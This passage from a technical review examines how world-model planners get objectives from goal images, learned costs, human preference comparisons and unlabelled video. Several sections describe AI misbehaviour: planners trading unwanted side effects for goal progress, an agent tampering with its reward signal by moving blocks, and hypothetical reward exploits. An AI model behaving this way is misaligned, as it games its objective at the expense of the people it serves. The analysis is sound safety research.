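Tech Times described 50.8% as the success rate under "clean conditions". That description understates how well the models perform their ordinary task and leaves out the first drop in success, which happened before any colours were changed.

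The row for the green landmark shows that LeWorldModel's success fell to 14% when the landmark was recoloured. Push-T shows this landmark as a fixed green T on the table. In the version that DINO-WM introduced, it is only a point of reference and does not mark the target, so recolouring it makes the task no harder for a person. The model worked with backgrounds close to white or green but failed on strong reds, blues and purples. Maes and colleagues suspect that it relies on particular contrasts between background and foreground. A new colour can disturb the encoding, the prediction and the distance to the goal at once, so these results do not show which of them fails.

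The size of the prediction error also does not show which plans will fail. For both LeWorldModel and PLDM, the errors on successful and failed plans largely overlapped, even in the least familiar scenes.

### The cup and the lamp

Better encoders may well fix the colour problem. A goal picture would still cause trouble with a perfect one, as a small example shows.

Suppose the latent state consists of two true facts about a room: the position of a cup, from 0 on the table to 1 on the shelf, and the brightness of a lamp, from 0 to 1. The cup is on the table and the lamp is on because someone is reading, so the agent starts at (0, 1). The user took the goal picture at noon, with the cup on the shelf and the lamp off. The goal embedding is therefore (1, 0). Within its planning horizon the robot has time either to place the cup, or to switch off the lamp and carry the cup halfway:

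$$\text{cup placed, lamp on:}\quad (1-1)^2+(1-0)^2=1$$

$$\text{cup halfway, lamp off:}\quad (0.5-1)^2+(0-0)^2=0.25$$

The planner chooses the second plan, which leaves the person who is reading without light. Using absolute differences gives the same choice, 0.5 versus 1. If the robot keeps replanning, it may finish moving the cup later, but the lamp will stay off because it is off in the goal picture.

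The request "put the cup on the shelf" specifies only where the cup should go, while a photograph of the goal sets a target for everything the encoder represents, including things the user never noticed. Tech Times reports a theorem by David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero that, under strict conditions on the data, planning in a learned latent space gives the same actions as planning with the true variables. The theorem would not help here, because the two numbers are already the true variables.

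In a real system, the weight of each feature depends on how much of the embedding it affects. Switching off a lamp could alter most of DINO-WM's 196 patches, while a cup might cover three. If the encoder discards a feature, users can't specify it with a photograph. Images decoded from LeWorldModel's predictions kept the general layout of a scene but lost details such as the exact angle of the gripper.

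The choice of encoder matters a great deal. When Zhou and colleagues replaced DINOv2's patch embeddings with its single embedding of the whole image, success on Push-T dropped from 90% to 44%. They attribute the drop to lost spatial detail, which a goal embedding also needs, though part of it may come from worse predictions.

The cost also depends only on the final state $s_T$. Two plans that end with the cup in the same place have the same cost, even if one of them swings it, full of coffee, over the reader's laptop. If the robot's elbow knocks over a vase just outside the frame, the cost doesn't change. It also leaves out anything a camera cannot capture, such as whether the reader agreed to have the lamp switched off.

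Suppose plates fill the shelf and the cup can get no further than 0.8. With the lamp off, the best available plan has a cost of $(0.8-1)^2=0.04$. The planner returns it like any other plan, and the robot pushes the cup against the plates. Engineers can't prevent this by telling the robot to stop and ask for help whenever the lowest cost exceeds some threshold. The plan that does what the user wanted has a cost of 1, so any threshold low enough to catch this failure would also flag that plan.

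Published success rates provide little information about how agents handle impossible goals. The benchmark takes each starting point and goal from the same recording, with the goal coming later, so the goal is known to be reachable. This is sensible for comparing planners, because even a good planner would fail to reach an impossible goal.

It also avoids the practical difficulty of obtaining a picture of a state that does not exist yet. A factory can photograph one finished part and reuse the picture thousands of times. But a person who wants an untidy kitchen cleaned would have to clean it first to photograph it, or get the goal embedding from another source, such as text.

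For some tasks, a picture is still a better instruction than text. Describing the exact angle of a T-shaped block in words is tedious, and Zhou and colleagues raise this as an objection to world models that depend on text. But a picture causes problems when the user cares about only a few of the things in view.

### More pictures

One fix is to show the agent intermediate goals as well. For pick-and-place, Assran and colleagues gave V-JEPA 2-AC three pictures: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination and the object in place. The planner worked towards the first for 4 time steps, the second for 10 and the last for 4. This helps when the robot must first do something that brings it no closer to the final picture, such as reaching away from the shelf to fetch the cup.

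Subgoals also give people some control over the route. But the planner can do anything between two pictures, and each picture adds irrelevant details of its own. The pictures also changed on a fixed schedule, so a failed grasp would not have delayed the switch to the next one.

A planner can also choose its own intermediate states. GRASP, one of the search methods in the benchmark's software, adjusts a chain of imagined states together with the actions, and penalises any state that the world model would not predict from the one before. This makes long plans easier to find but gives the user no additional control, because the planner picks the subgoals.

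Several pictures of the same outcome would deal with the lamp more directly. Suppose the user supplies one picture with the lamp off, (1, 0), and another with it on, (1, 1), and the planner uses the distance to whichever is nearer:

$$\min_k\;\lVert s_T-s_g^{(k)}\rVert^2$$

Placing the cup with the lamp on is now at distance 0 from a goal embedding, so the robot chooses it. But this method can require many pictures. Covering every combination of ten irrelevant on-off features would take 1,024. Averaging the embeddings is an unreliable shortcut because the average here is (1, 0.5), and a robot with access to a dimmer would turn the lamp to half brightness.

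### Learning the distance

Engineers can also replace the squared distance with a trained function, such as a network that estimates how many more actions the agent would need to reach the goal. Some forms of reinforcement learning can train this network from recordings. If flipping the switch takes one action and moving the cup the rest of the way takes four, the plan that places the cup ends one action from the goal and the halfway plan ends four actions from it, so the planner now ranks them correctly.

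Such a function should also heavily penalize breaking a vase in full view, which is an advantage, because no sequence of actions can repair the vase. But the network could learn this only from recordings that include broken vases, which careful demonstrators rarely produce. The function also measures effort, not importance, so once the cup is on the shelf, the robot switches off the lamp because it is the only remaining difference from the goal.

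Results with learned costs are mixed so far. TD-MPC2 plans using networks trained to predict reward and long-term value. It does well when it can act in the environment and learn from the results. Trained only on fixed recordings, it scored 12% on Push-T and 4% on the cube task in the benchmark. Its states drifted away from those in the recordings, and Maes and colleagues conjecture that its unfamiliar actions led the predictor to make errors. This is an example of a planner reaching states where its own model is wrong, but it doesn't show that the learned cost caused the low scores.

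A learned cost function could reflect what people care about if it were trained on their judgments of outcomes, but a distance learned from recordings alone contains no such information.

### Adding terms to the cost

The remaining repair is to keep the goal picture and add penalties of the kind LeCun proposes. A general penalty on side effects looks promising, because it would not require engineers to list every lamp and vase. One version charges the agent for ending far from where it started:

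$$\lVert s_T-s_g\rVert^2+\mu\,\lVert s_T-s_0\rVert^2$$

In the example, the loss is $1+\mu$ for placing the cup, $0.25+1.25\mu$ for the halfway plan, and 2 for doing nothing. Placing the cup beats the halfway plan only if $\mu$ is greater than 3, and beats doing nothing only if $\mu$ is less than 1, so no value of $\mu$ produces the behaviour the user wants. The side-effect penalty also applies to moving the cup.

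Penalizing only changes to the lamp, with a term $\lambda(b-1)^2$ where $b$ is its brightness, does work once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.75. But an engineer has to think of the lamp beforehand and find its brightness in the latent state. In a model like LeWorldModel, whose training objective stays the same when the latent space is rotated, brightness may be spread over all 192 numbers in that state.

The benchmark's software includes a search method that makes it harder for the planner to trade a guardrail for progress towards the goal. Write $J$ for the distance to the goal and let each constraint $g_j$ be zero or negative when the plan is acceptable. The method minimises

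$$J+\sum_j\lambda_j\,g_j+\rho\sum_j\max(0,g_j)^2$$

After each round it raises $\lambda_j$ if the candidate plans violate that constraint on average, and it raises $\rho$ up to a set maximum, so the penalty for violations grows as the search goes on. However, the published pseudocode returns the candidate with the lowest $J$ without checking whether it satisfies the constraints, and an engineer using the method for safety would want to add that check. The benchmark's main planning results come from the cross-entropy method, so they don't show how well the constraints hold.

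Limits on actions are easier to enforce. V-JEPA 2-AC's planner considers only movements of up to about 13 centimetres at a time, because larger ones were rare in its training data. The engineers could set that limit without interpreting the latent state. Protecting the vase requires either a function that recognises it in the latent state or examples of states to avoid, which safety filters can also take as pictures. If the vase is outside the frame, the robot needs another camera before either method can work.

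## Learning the objective from human judgments of clips and imagined futures

People can usually watch two videos of a robot tidying a kitchen and say which went better, even if they can't write a cost function for a tidy kitchen and have no photograph of one. Engineers can train a network on many such choices and use its output as the agent's objective, without giving the agent any words.

### Choosing between two clips

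Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that this works for fairly complex behaviour. Simulated agents started out moving at random, and people compared pairs of clips of one to two seconds each. They could pick a clip, call a tie or answer that they couldn't tell. A network gives each moment of a clip a reward, the negative of a cost, and the rewards add up to a total for the clip. If the totals are $R_1$ and $R_2$, the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, predicts how often people will choose the first clip:

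$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

Totals of 2 and 1 give $7.39/(7.39+2.72)$, a 73% chance of preferring the first clip. Totals of 12 and 11 give the same answer, because only the difference matters. Training adjusts the network so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible, which means minimising

$$-\sum \log P(\text{chosen}\succ\text{rejected})$$

The agent learns to maximise the predicted reward while people compare new clips of its current behaviour. These comparisons have to continue as the agent learns. When they came only from the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless rallies.

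Agents trained with 700 human comparisons of clips per task nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robot tasks. It is unclear how anyone would write a reward function for a backflip, but a one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

The agent has to act before people can judge its behavior. This is fine in a simulator, but a real robot would have to spill soup before anyone could mark spilling as bad.

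### Asking about things that have not happened

With a world model, people can judge the spill without anyone getting wet. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, call their version ReQueST. It searches a model of the environment for imagined trajectories $\tau$ that are worth asking about, and a user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. The search solves

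$$\max_\tau\; J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)$$

Here $p(\tau)$ is the probability of the trajectory under the world model, so a larger $\lambda$ keeps the questions more realistic. $J$ measures how useful the labels would be, and ReQueST uses four versions of it:

- **Uncertainty.** It looks for trajectories on which four separately trained reward networks disagree most.
- **High predicted reward.** Some of these trajectories will be bad ones that the networks score too highly, and the user can mark them down.
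- **Low predicted reward.** These supply examples of danger, which ordinary recordings rarely contain.
- **Novelty.** These lie far from everything the user has already labelled.

In one test, an agent had to reach a goal region on a map and avoid a trap. The researchers trained it from a corner far from the trap and tested it from a corner close to the trap. At first the reward networks wrongly gave high scores to the area beyond the goal. The high-reward queries were about that area, and the labels corrected the mistake. The networks then recognised 100% of the unsafe states, and the agent never entered the trap. With methods limited to queries about places the agent had visited, the networks never learned about the trap, and the agents failed 75% of the time.

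The researchers acknowledge that they designed this test to suit their method. They wrote the model of the environment by hand, each query could jump to any point on the map, and a program simulated the user. When the agent started from the same corner in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the other methods. ReQueST also beat the other methods in Car Racing, a top-down video game, where it used a learned world model. Low-reward queries helped most there, and realistic queries worked better than unconstrained ones, which can be hard for a person to interpret.

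High-reward queries partially answer Byrnes's objection to LeCun's fixed cost. A search for the scene with the highest "prosociality" score might find one of people strapped to beds on morphine drips, which raters could reject before any robot acted. This would require a far better world model than any discussed here, and raters would correct only the exploits that the search found.

### Apples near a cliff edge

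*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with real people and a first-person view of a 3D arena. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours steering an agent around the arena, which had apples to eat and, in one version, an open edge to fall off. These recordings trained the world model. Labelling took only 10 hours, during which contractors drew reward curves for 700 imagined clips. The curves rose as the agent approached an apple and went negative near the edge.

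The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning ate all three, but fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning. ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, depending on the size of the arena, and all of its falls during training were the contractors' own mistakes. Repeating the process without the recordings of those falls did not significantly change the final agent's safety. Apparently it was enough for people to mark the area near the edge as bad, even if the world model's training data contained no falls.

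In another version of the arena, the distance between two red blocks determined the ordinary agent's reward. That agent learned to move the blocks apart and mostly ignored the apples. ReQueST's agent, whose reward came from human labels that marked the blocks as dangerous, was the only one that could do the task. This is a good result on a small example of tampering, but the contractors knew which objects were dangerous. Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems may tamper in ways that people cannot recognise.

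The labels weren't enough on their own either. The curves rewarded being close to an apple, so the best plan would have been to walk up to one and stay there. Engineers therefore added a bonus of 100 points whenever the predicted reward suddenly dropped from high to low, as it does when the agent eats an apple and the apple disappears. With the simpler labels of the 2019 study, the agent barely managed to eat one apple, because only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed an apple being eaten.

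The method also needs near misses, which are scarce in some situations. For example, a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe almost instantly, which leaves few warning states to label. The team could not use the world model to check the finished agent either, because the model's predictions did not stay coherent for a whole episode, which lasts about 15 seconds at most.

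### Playing inside the world model

Searching for good clips to ask about can be slow. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues ran ReQueST on Car Racing. Computing one 50-step clip took more than three minutes, so the 75 clips behind one of ReQueST's best reward models took four hours. In their own method, DROPJ, a person plays the game inside the world model for five minutes, sometimes driving off the road on purpose. A program then cuts the recordings into clips and pairs them at random. The person says whether each clip is safe and, if both are, which is better.

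The safety answers change what the reward network learns. If the first clip is safe and the second is not, the target probability for the first is 1. If both are safe and the person prefers the first, the target is 0.75. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the network matches 0.75 exactly when the first clip's total reward exceeds the second's by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. No finite difference gives a probability of 1, so training keeps pushing the total rewards of safe and unsafe clips further apart.

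The researchers used 500 human comparisons, which took about 8 seconds each, or 66 minutes in total. The car spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on plain preferences, but it scored lower than the best of them because it slowed down for turns. These results come from ten test drives per method and mostly from one person's labels. A car trained on a second person's labels also stayed off the grass. Among the comparisons both people labeled, they disagreed on 2% of those that involved danger and 23% of the others.

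Kazantzidis and colleagues also state a theorem that reward models trained this way prioritise safe behaviour. The proof shows that safety labels affect the network more than ordinary preferences do during training, at least while its predictions are uncertain. It does not bound how often the agent will act unsafely. After the team added potholes and other cars to the road, weighting all safety labels above ordinary preferences reduced collisions with cars, but the agent hit more potholes and spent more time on the grass.

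Corrupting 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips did little harm, but the method broke down once more than 15% of the answers about danger were wrong. The method therefore depends on people who can reliably recognise danger in the clips they see.

### When the clip itself is wrong

The two labellers both skipped 172 of 600 pairs, some because the world model had produced visible nonsense and others because the choice was debatable. Visible nonsense is an easier problem than a wrong prediction that looks plausible. Suppose a world model wrongly predicts that soup stays in a tilted pot. People would accurately judge the outcome in the clip as fine, but that outcome won't happen, and the planner would later use the same wrong prediction to choose its actions.

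Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, use comparisons to correct the world model instead. In their example, one clip shows an agent reaching its goal in three steps by passing through a wall, and another shows it walking around in seven. Someone asked which is better at the task may choose the shortcut and so reward the error. Someone asked which is more realistic will probably choose the longer route. The training uses the Bradley-Terry formula again, but replaces the total reward with the log-probability of the clip under the world model:

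$$\ell(\tau)=\sum_t \log p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Choosing the realistic clip makes the world model more likely to predict that clip's transitions. Training a world model from scratch this way is very inefficient, as it took about a million comparisons to reach errors comparable to those from 1,000 recorded transitions. Repairing an existing model takes far fewer comparisons. In a 10-by-10 maze, 1,600 comparisons concentrated on uncertain states raised the model's accuracy from 87.6% to 97.2%, while the same number spread evenly raised it to 93.2%.

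However, the answers came from a program that knew the true outcomes. People easily notice when someone walks through a wall, and the method aims only at such obvious errors. It would not help much with a slight mistake about how far a pot can tilt.

A JEPA predicts latent states, so it produces no video for people to judge. Engineers would have to train a decoder to turn those states into images. If the images lost as much detail as LeWorldModel's did, nobody could tell from them whether a grip was secure.

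Even a perfect video doesn't show raters everything relevant to their judgment. Christiano and colleagues removed the usual penalties for large joint forces from their robot tasks because raters couldn't see the forces. A two-second clip also can't show harm that appears an hour later.

### What one choice tells the agent

In the cup and lamp example, a rater prefers a clip that ends with the cup on the shelf and the lamp on to one that ends with the cup halfway to the shelf and the lamp off. A reward for putting cups on shelves would explain this choice, but so would a reward for keeping lamps lit. Telling the two rewards apart requires at least one more pair, such as two clips that differ only in the lamp.

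Something similar may have happened in Car Racing. DROPJ's car still drove well when the researchers changed the colour of either the grass or the road, but much worse when they changed both. The labels did not indicate that colour was irrelevant, and Kazantzidis and colleagues think the reward network had learned to associate grey with road and green with grass.

Researchers have tried to recover the reasons behind raters' choices. *PRIMT* (2025) copies a preferred trajectory and changes a few steps, so that a different verdict can be traced to those steps, though its feedback comes from large pretrained models, not people. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people attach a reason label to each choice, and the reward model learns to predict the label too. DROPJ's safety questions have the same purpose. These labels help only with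 reasons that the designers anticipated. A rater who objects to switching off the lamp because someone is reading can record that reason only if there is a label for it.

A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, so picking out one rule from a million candidates takes at least 20 comparisons, even if every question is perfectly chosen and every answer is correct. In practice it takes far more. For the one-legged robot's basic task, the contractors of 2017 read a two-sentence instruction to prefer clips in which the robot's centre moved to the right and, if two clips were about equal, to choose the one with the higher centre. They then made 700 comparisons to convey this to the agent. At three to five seconds each, the comparisons took 35 to 58 minutes, while reading the instruction took a few seconds.

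This comparison somewhat understates how well clicking works, because a sentence works so quickly only when a language model has already learned what the words mean, whereas the reward network started from nothing. People can also recognise a good backflip more easily than they can describe one. But the contractors also needed written instructions, and the wording mattered. On a task with a four-legged robot, human choices worked better than automatic ones based on the true reward, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer robots that stood upright.

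Exceptions widen the gap between instructing a language model and training a reward network. If the user decides that the robot may switch off the lamp after midnight when nobody is in the room, a language model can be told this in one sentence, but a reward network must be retrained on clips of occupied and empty rooms, before and after midnight, with the time visible.

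## Learning how people behave from unlabelled video

A person comparing clips for an hour can give a reward network a few hundred judgments, but the internet has an enormous amount of video of people cooking, carrying things and making room for each other. If a model could learn from this video how people usually behave, engineers would need to specify much less. For example, a robot might carry a knife with the point down because nearly everyone in its training videos did.

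Learning behaviour from video is difficult because video shows what people do without recording their actions in a form a machine could repeat. A clip of someone pouring soup shows the pot tilting but not the forces in the wrist, and a recording of a video game shows the character jumping but not which key the player pressed.

### Filling in the missing actions

One solution is to train a separate model to infer the actions. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022), from OpenAI, did this for Minecraft, an open-ended game about gathering materials and building things. Paid contractors played the game while software logged their keypresses and mouse movements. The researchers used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers what the player did at a given moment from the frames before and after it. The model got 90.6% of keypresses right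 on recordings not used in training.

They then ran it on about 70,000 hours of online Minecraft video, which gave every frame an estimated action $\hat a_t$. Finally, they trained a policy $\pi$ to predict those actions from the frames $x$, by minimising

$$-\sum_{t}\log \pi(\hat a_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_t),\qquad \hat a_t\sim p_{\text{inverse}}(a_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_T)$$

The inverse dynamics model infers the action at frame $t$ from the whole clip, up to its last frame $T$. The policy has to predict the action from only the frames up to $t$, because later frames don't exist yet when an agent is playing the game. This is much harder. Once a door is open, it's easy to tell that the player opened it, but predicting this a second earlier requires guessing what the player wants. The inverse model needed only about a hundredth as much data as a policy trained on the same recordings. Later tests suggested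 that 100 hours of contractor play would have been nearly as good as 1,962.

The policy learned to chop down trees, swim and hunt, though not very efficiently. It made 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. Baker and colleagues then fine-tuned it on videos of the early game and rewarded it for collecting each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes. The table shows how often it obtained three of those items within 10 minutes.

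| Item | Agent | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

An agent with no pretraining earned almost no reward, because collecting a single log takes 60 attack actions in a row, which random keypresses almost never produce.

The reward training also included a penalty that kept the agent close to the pretrained policy, and so to the way people play, as it pursued the reward. Without the penalty, the agent got stuck at the simplest items, probably because it forgot skills such as making a pickaxe before it had a chance to use them.

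Overseers had little control over this policy except through more training, because it acted only on what it had recently seen. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) notes that the policy's 128-frame memory covers only 6.4 seconds. If another player fenced off a chest and the policy then looked away for ten seconds, its input would no longer show that the chest was off limits.

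### Codes for whatever changed

Software can log keypresses, but nobody has a comparable log for most of what people do with their hands. Latent actions avoid the need for one during the first stage of training. An inverse model looks at two successive frames and produces a short code $z_t$, and a forward model has to predict the second frame from the first frame and the code:

$$z_t=\text{Inv}(x_t,x_{t+1}),\qquad \min\;\lVert x_{t+1}-\text{Pred}(x_t,z_t)\rVert^2$$

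The code has to be small, or the inverse model could copy the next frame into it. A small code forces the model to keep only the difference between the frames, and in a simple game the most compact description of that difference is the button the player pressed.

Schmidt and Jiang tried this on 16 video games in *Learning to Act without Actions* (2023), using a method called LAPO. The codes often formed clusters that matched the real buttons, although LAPO learned them without action labels. Schmidt and Jiang then trained a policy to predict the codes and a small decoder to turn them into button presses. About 200 labelled examples were enough for the decoder, and the resulting agent did better than ordinary reinforcement learning after 4 million steps.

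*Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea at a much larger scale. The model has 11 billion parameters and learned from 30,000 hours of online videos of platform games. It has only eight codes, so the code for each frame carries three bits. A person picks one of the eight and the model generates the next frame. Nobody knows in advance what each code does, but its effect stays the same from scene to scene, so people can learn the codes like the buttons on an unfamiliar controller.

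LAPA extended latent actions to real robots. Ye, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Action Pretraining from Videos*, trained a model with 4,096 possible codes, had an image-and-text model learn to predict the codes from a picture and a written instruction, and then fine-tuned it on 150 labelled robot runs per task. LAPA therefore takes instructions in words, but its action codes come from video alone. The researchers tested each model 54 times on a real arm, with partial credit for partial success:

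| What the model learned from before fine-tuning | Average success |
|---|---|
| No robot or human manipulation videos | 21.2% |
| 220,000 videos of people handling objects (LAPA) | 34.0% |
| Robot recordings from many laboratories, actions removed (LAPA) | 50.1% |
| Robot recordings from many laboratories, with actions (OpenVLA) | 43.9% |

The human videos clearly helped. LAPA's lead over OpenVLA could be chance, because it was small and each model had 54 trials. LAPA was better at reaching for objects but worse at picking them up, mostly because it closed the gripper too early. This suggests that the codes captured the general direction of a movement better than the fine detail, which a robot would need in order to be gentle.

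### When a passer-by becomes an action

Nothing in the training objective tells the code to describe the agent's own action. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, worked out what it describes instead, for a simplified model with only linear maps. They split the change between two frames into the part the agent caused, $q$, and everything else, $\varepsilon$. One matrix, $D$, compresses the change into a code and another, $B$, expands it again. If both parts of the change are uncorrelated with the current frame, training minimises

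$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert (q+\varepsilon)-BD(q+\varepsilon)\rVert^2$$

This is principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that keeps the directions in which data vary most. It uses only the sum $q+\varepsilon$, so it cannot identify who caused a change.

Suppose a robot arm's movements change the image with a variance of 1, a person walking past in the background changes it with a variance of 4, and the code has room for one number. Encoding the arm's movement leaves an error of 4, while encoding the passer-by's leaves an error of 1, so training treats the passer-by's movement as the "action". A shaking camera is often worse because it moves the whole picture, while a gripper moves only a small part of it. Ye and colleagues found codes for changes of camera viewpoint when they trained on human videos.

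In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated walking and running bodies. They played videos in the background, shook the camera and changed the body's colour. LAPO then did worse than imitating the few examples with known actions. An improved version made the codes eight times better at predicting the true actions, partly by making them much larger, but the resulting agents still performed poorly. Using the known actions while learning the codes helped most. Labels for about 2.5% of the data multiplied performance by 4.2 on average, bringing it to almost half of what imitation achieved with every action labelled.

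In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, labels for 1% of the data were enough. *LAFP* (2026) reports that studies consistently find that labelling around 10% significantly improves imitation. Another remedy is to train on several camera views of the same event. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (2025) proves that a variant of LAPO recovers suitable action codes under certain conditions, but video of a street full of strangers is unlikely to meet them. *GWM-VLA* (2026) still lists camera motion and changing backgrounds as problems for this kind of training.

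The code can also contain part of the next frame. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of clips in which two different robots made the same movement. LAPA's inverse model received a first frame showing one robot and a next frame showing the other. The forward model then used the resulting code to predict the next frame from the first robot's frame. If the code had contained only the action, the prediction would have shown the first robot in its new position. It looked like the second robot instead, so the code had carried over that robot's appearance.

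An overseer therefore can't assume that a "latent action" represents an action. Someone who tests a code on a few scenes and labels it "move left" may have labelled a camera turn.

### Codes learned from ordinary video

Most of these models learned from games or tidy laboratory scenes. In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) instead used a large collection of YouTube videos. They kept V-JEPA 2's video encoder frozen and trained the inverse and forward models to predict its latent states rather than pixels. LeCun, a co-author, referred to the work in his April lecture.

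The study compared three ways of limiting the code: choosing it from a fixed list, adding noise to it, and pushing most of its numbers towards zero. The fixed list, which LAPO, Genie and LAPA all use, worked poorly on ordinary video. When a man walked into a room, it produced something like a blob, while the other two methods captured him properly.

To check for copying, Garrido and colleagues joined unrelated videos together. If the code had held the entire next frame, the model could have predicted the new scene easily, but the prediction error at least doubled. This seems to conflict with what Lee and colleagues found in LAPA. However, LAPA predicts pixels and learned from narrower data. A test with sudden scene changes also would not detect a code that copies only part of a frame, and Garrido and colleagues did see a little of the new scene leak through.

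The codes describe movement at a particular place in the picture. Applying the code from a video of a man moving left to a video of a flying ball made the ball stop and move left too. Applying a walking motion to a scene with two people moved only the person nearest to the original walker's position. Internet videos show many kinds of bodies, and the camera's viewpoint is the only thing they share.

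A robot can still use such a model. The researchers trained a small controller on labelled robot recordings to translate the arm's real commands into codes, using the camera image as context. A planner then searched over the real commands. On recordings of a real arm moving to a given position, its plans ended about as close to the goal as those of V-JEPA 2-AC, which had learned with known actions from the start. That is a good result for a model that learned its codes from YouTube, though reaching a position is one of the easiest tasks in robotics. Training on more videos did not clearly improve planning.

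The controller may also matter for safety, because this model treats a person entering the room as an "action", just like an arm moving. A planner that searched over the codes directly might try to get soup past a child by choosing the code in which the child steps aside. Its world model would predict a safe trip, and the guardrail cost would be zero. Searching over the robot's own commands prevents this particular mistake, if the controller has learned to translate them correctly. Garrido and colleagues leave most work on planning directly with codes for later.

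Predicting many steps ahead also remains a weakness. *ReLAP* (2026) notes that most methods train codes on single transitions. It instead trains them on sequences in which the model must continue from its own earlier predictions.

### Rewarding behaviour that looks likely

Video can also supply a reward. *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduces VIPER, which starts with a model trained to predict videos of experts doing a task. The agent then practises, and at each step its reward is the log-probability that the video model gave to the frame that actually followed:

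$$r_t=\log p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{t-k+1},\dots,x_t)$$

VIPER changes the agent until its behaviour looks like the experts', and it needs no action labels or human ratings. It leaves the video model unchanged, whereas RENEW adjusts the world model.

The choice of videos therefore sets the objective, which rewards whatever is common in them. Suppose that in 99 of 100 clips a person carrying soup down a hallway keeps walking, and in one clip the person stops. If we treat each outcome as a single event, the reward is $\log 0.99\approx-0.01$ for walking on and $\log 0.01\approx-4.6$ for stopping. A robot that stops because it has detected a gas leak still gets $-4.6$, because gas doesn't show up on camera.

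The method would do better with a visible hazard. If the training videos include children in hallways, most people in those clips will stop, and the model will assign a high likelihood to a robot stopping too. A likelihood reward can therefore enforce a norm that people usually follow, as long as the videos show the circumstances that call for it. It can't distinguish a rare act of good judgment from a rare mistake.

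### What video can teach about norms

Minecraft provides a small amount of direct evidence. The policy learned from videos of online players to hunt animals and take rare items from village chests. Baker and colleagues then fine-tuned it on recordings of contractors who had ten minutes to build a basic house, and it raided villages more often than before. Raiding is a normal and harmless part of the game, but the same training on videos of burglars would have taught burglary, because this kind of training makes the policy more likely to do whatever the people on screen did. The researchers warn that agents trained on internet video could end up "emulating inappropriate behavior".

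So models can learn habits as well as skills from video, including unintended ones. The experiments above measured things like items collected, objects grasped and distance to a goal, so they don't establish whether a model trained on video would treat people considerately. The arguments on either side are largely conjecture.

The hopeful argument is that video shows many of people's manners. People hand over scissors handle first, let others out of a lift before getting in, and slow down near small children. A model that predicts video well has to predict these behaviours. It probably also has to represent what people want, since that is often the best guide to what they will do next. Baker and colleagues suggest that features trained to predict human actions might contain the most important information in a scene.

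But many norms depend on facts that the camera never records. One man takes a bicycle from a rack because it is his, and another steals one whose owner left it unlocked. Write $v$ for the video of either event. After watching it, the odds that the man owns the bicycle are

$$\frac{P(\text{owner}\mid v)}{P(\text{thief}\mid v)}=\frac{P(v\mid\text{owner})}{P(v\mid\text{thief})}\times\frac{P(\text{owner})}{P(\text{thief})}$$

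If both men move the same way, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the model learns nothing about ownership from the video. A longer video might show the real owner coming back and looking upset, but most clips end before then.

Refusals are even harder to see. On video, a nurse who decides not to read a patient's letter looks the same as one who hasn't noticed it. In a novel or on an advice forum, she might say that the letter is private, which gives the rule and the reason for it. Text that describes bad behaviour also often includes someone's objection to it. Silent footage of cruelty might show a horrified bystander or people laughing. A soundtrack would help, mainly because it includes speech, but a model that learns from speech is no longer learning without language.

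Internet video is also an unrepresentative sample of human behaviour. People upload fights, pranks and accidents because they are unusual, and seldom upload ordinary, sensible behaviour. Engineers can filter the videos, as Baker and colleagues did when they trained a classifier on 8,800 images to remove clips with logos or the wrong game mode. Conduct that is wrong only because someone didn't consent to it is much harder to filter out.

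A habit that everyone follows can cause a different problem. Zhang and colleagues found that when an action follows predictably from the scene, their linear model builds the action's effect into the forward model and leaves it out of the code. If every cook in the training videos turns off the stove after lifting the pan, a model could learn that stoves go off once the pan is lifted. A robot planning with that model would expect the stove to turn itself off. Labelled robot recordings, or a few videos of cooks who forget to turn off the stove, might correct this. Otherwise, the robot would be most likely to omit the precautions that people take most consistently.

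A model that has learned every human norm might still not follow any of them. In LeCun's design, an agent could accurately predict that taking a man's chair will upset him and still take it, because its cost function doesn't penalize upsetting him.

Engineers could connect the two by adding a term to the planner's cost that penalises unusual behaviour:

$$C_{\text{task}}+C_{\text{guardrails}}-\beta\sum_t\log p_{\text{human}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t)$$

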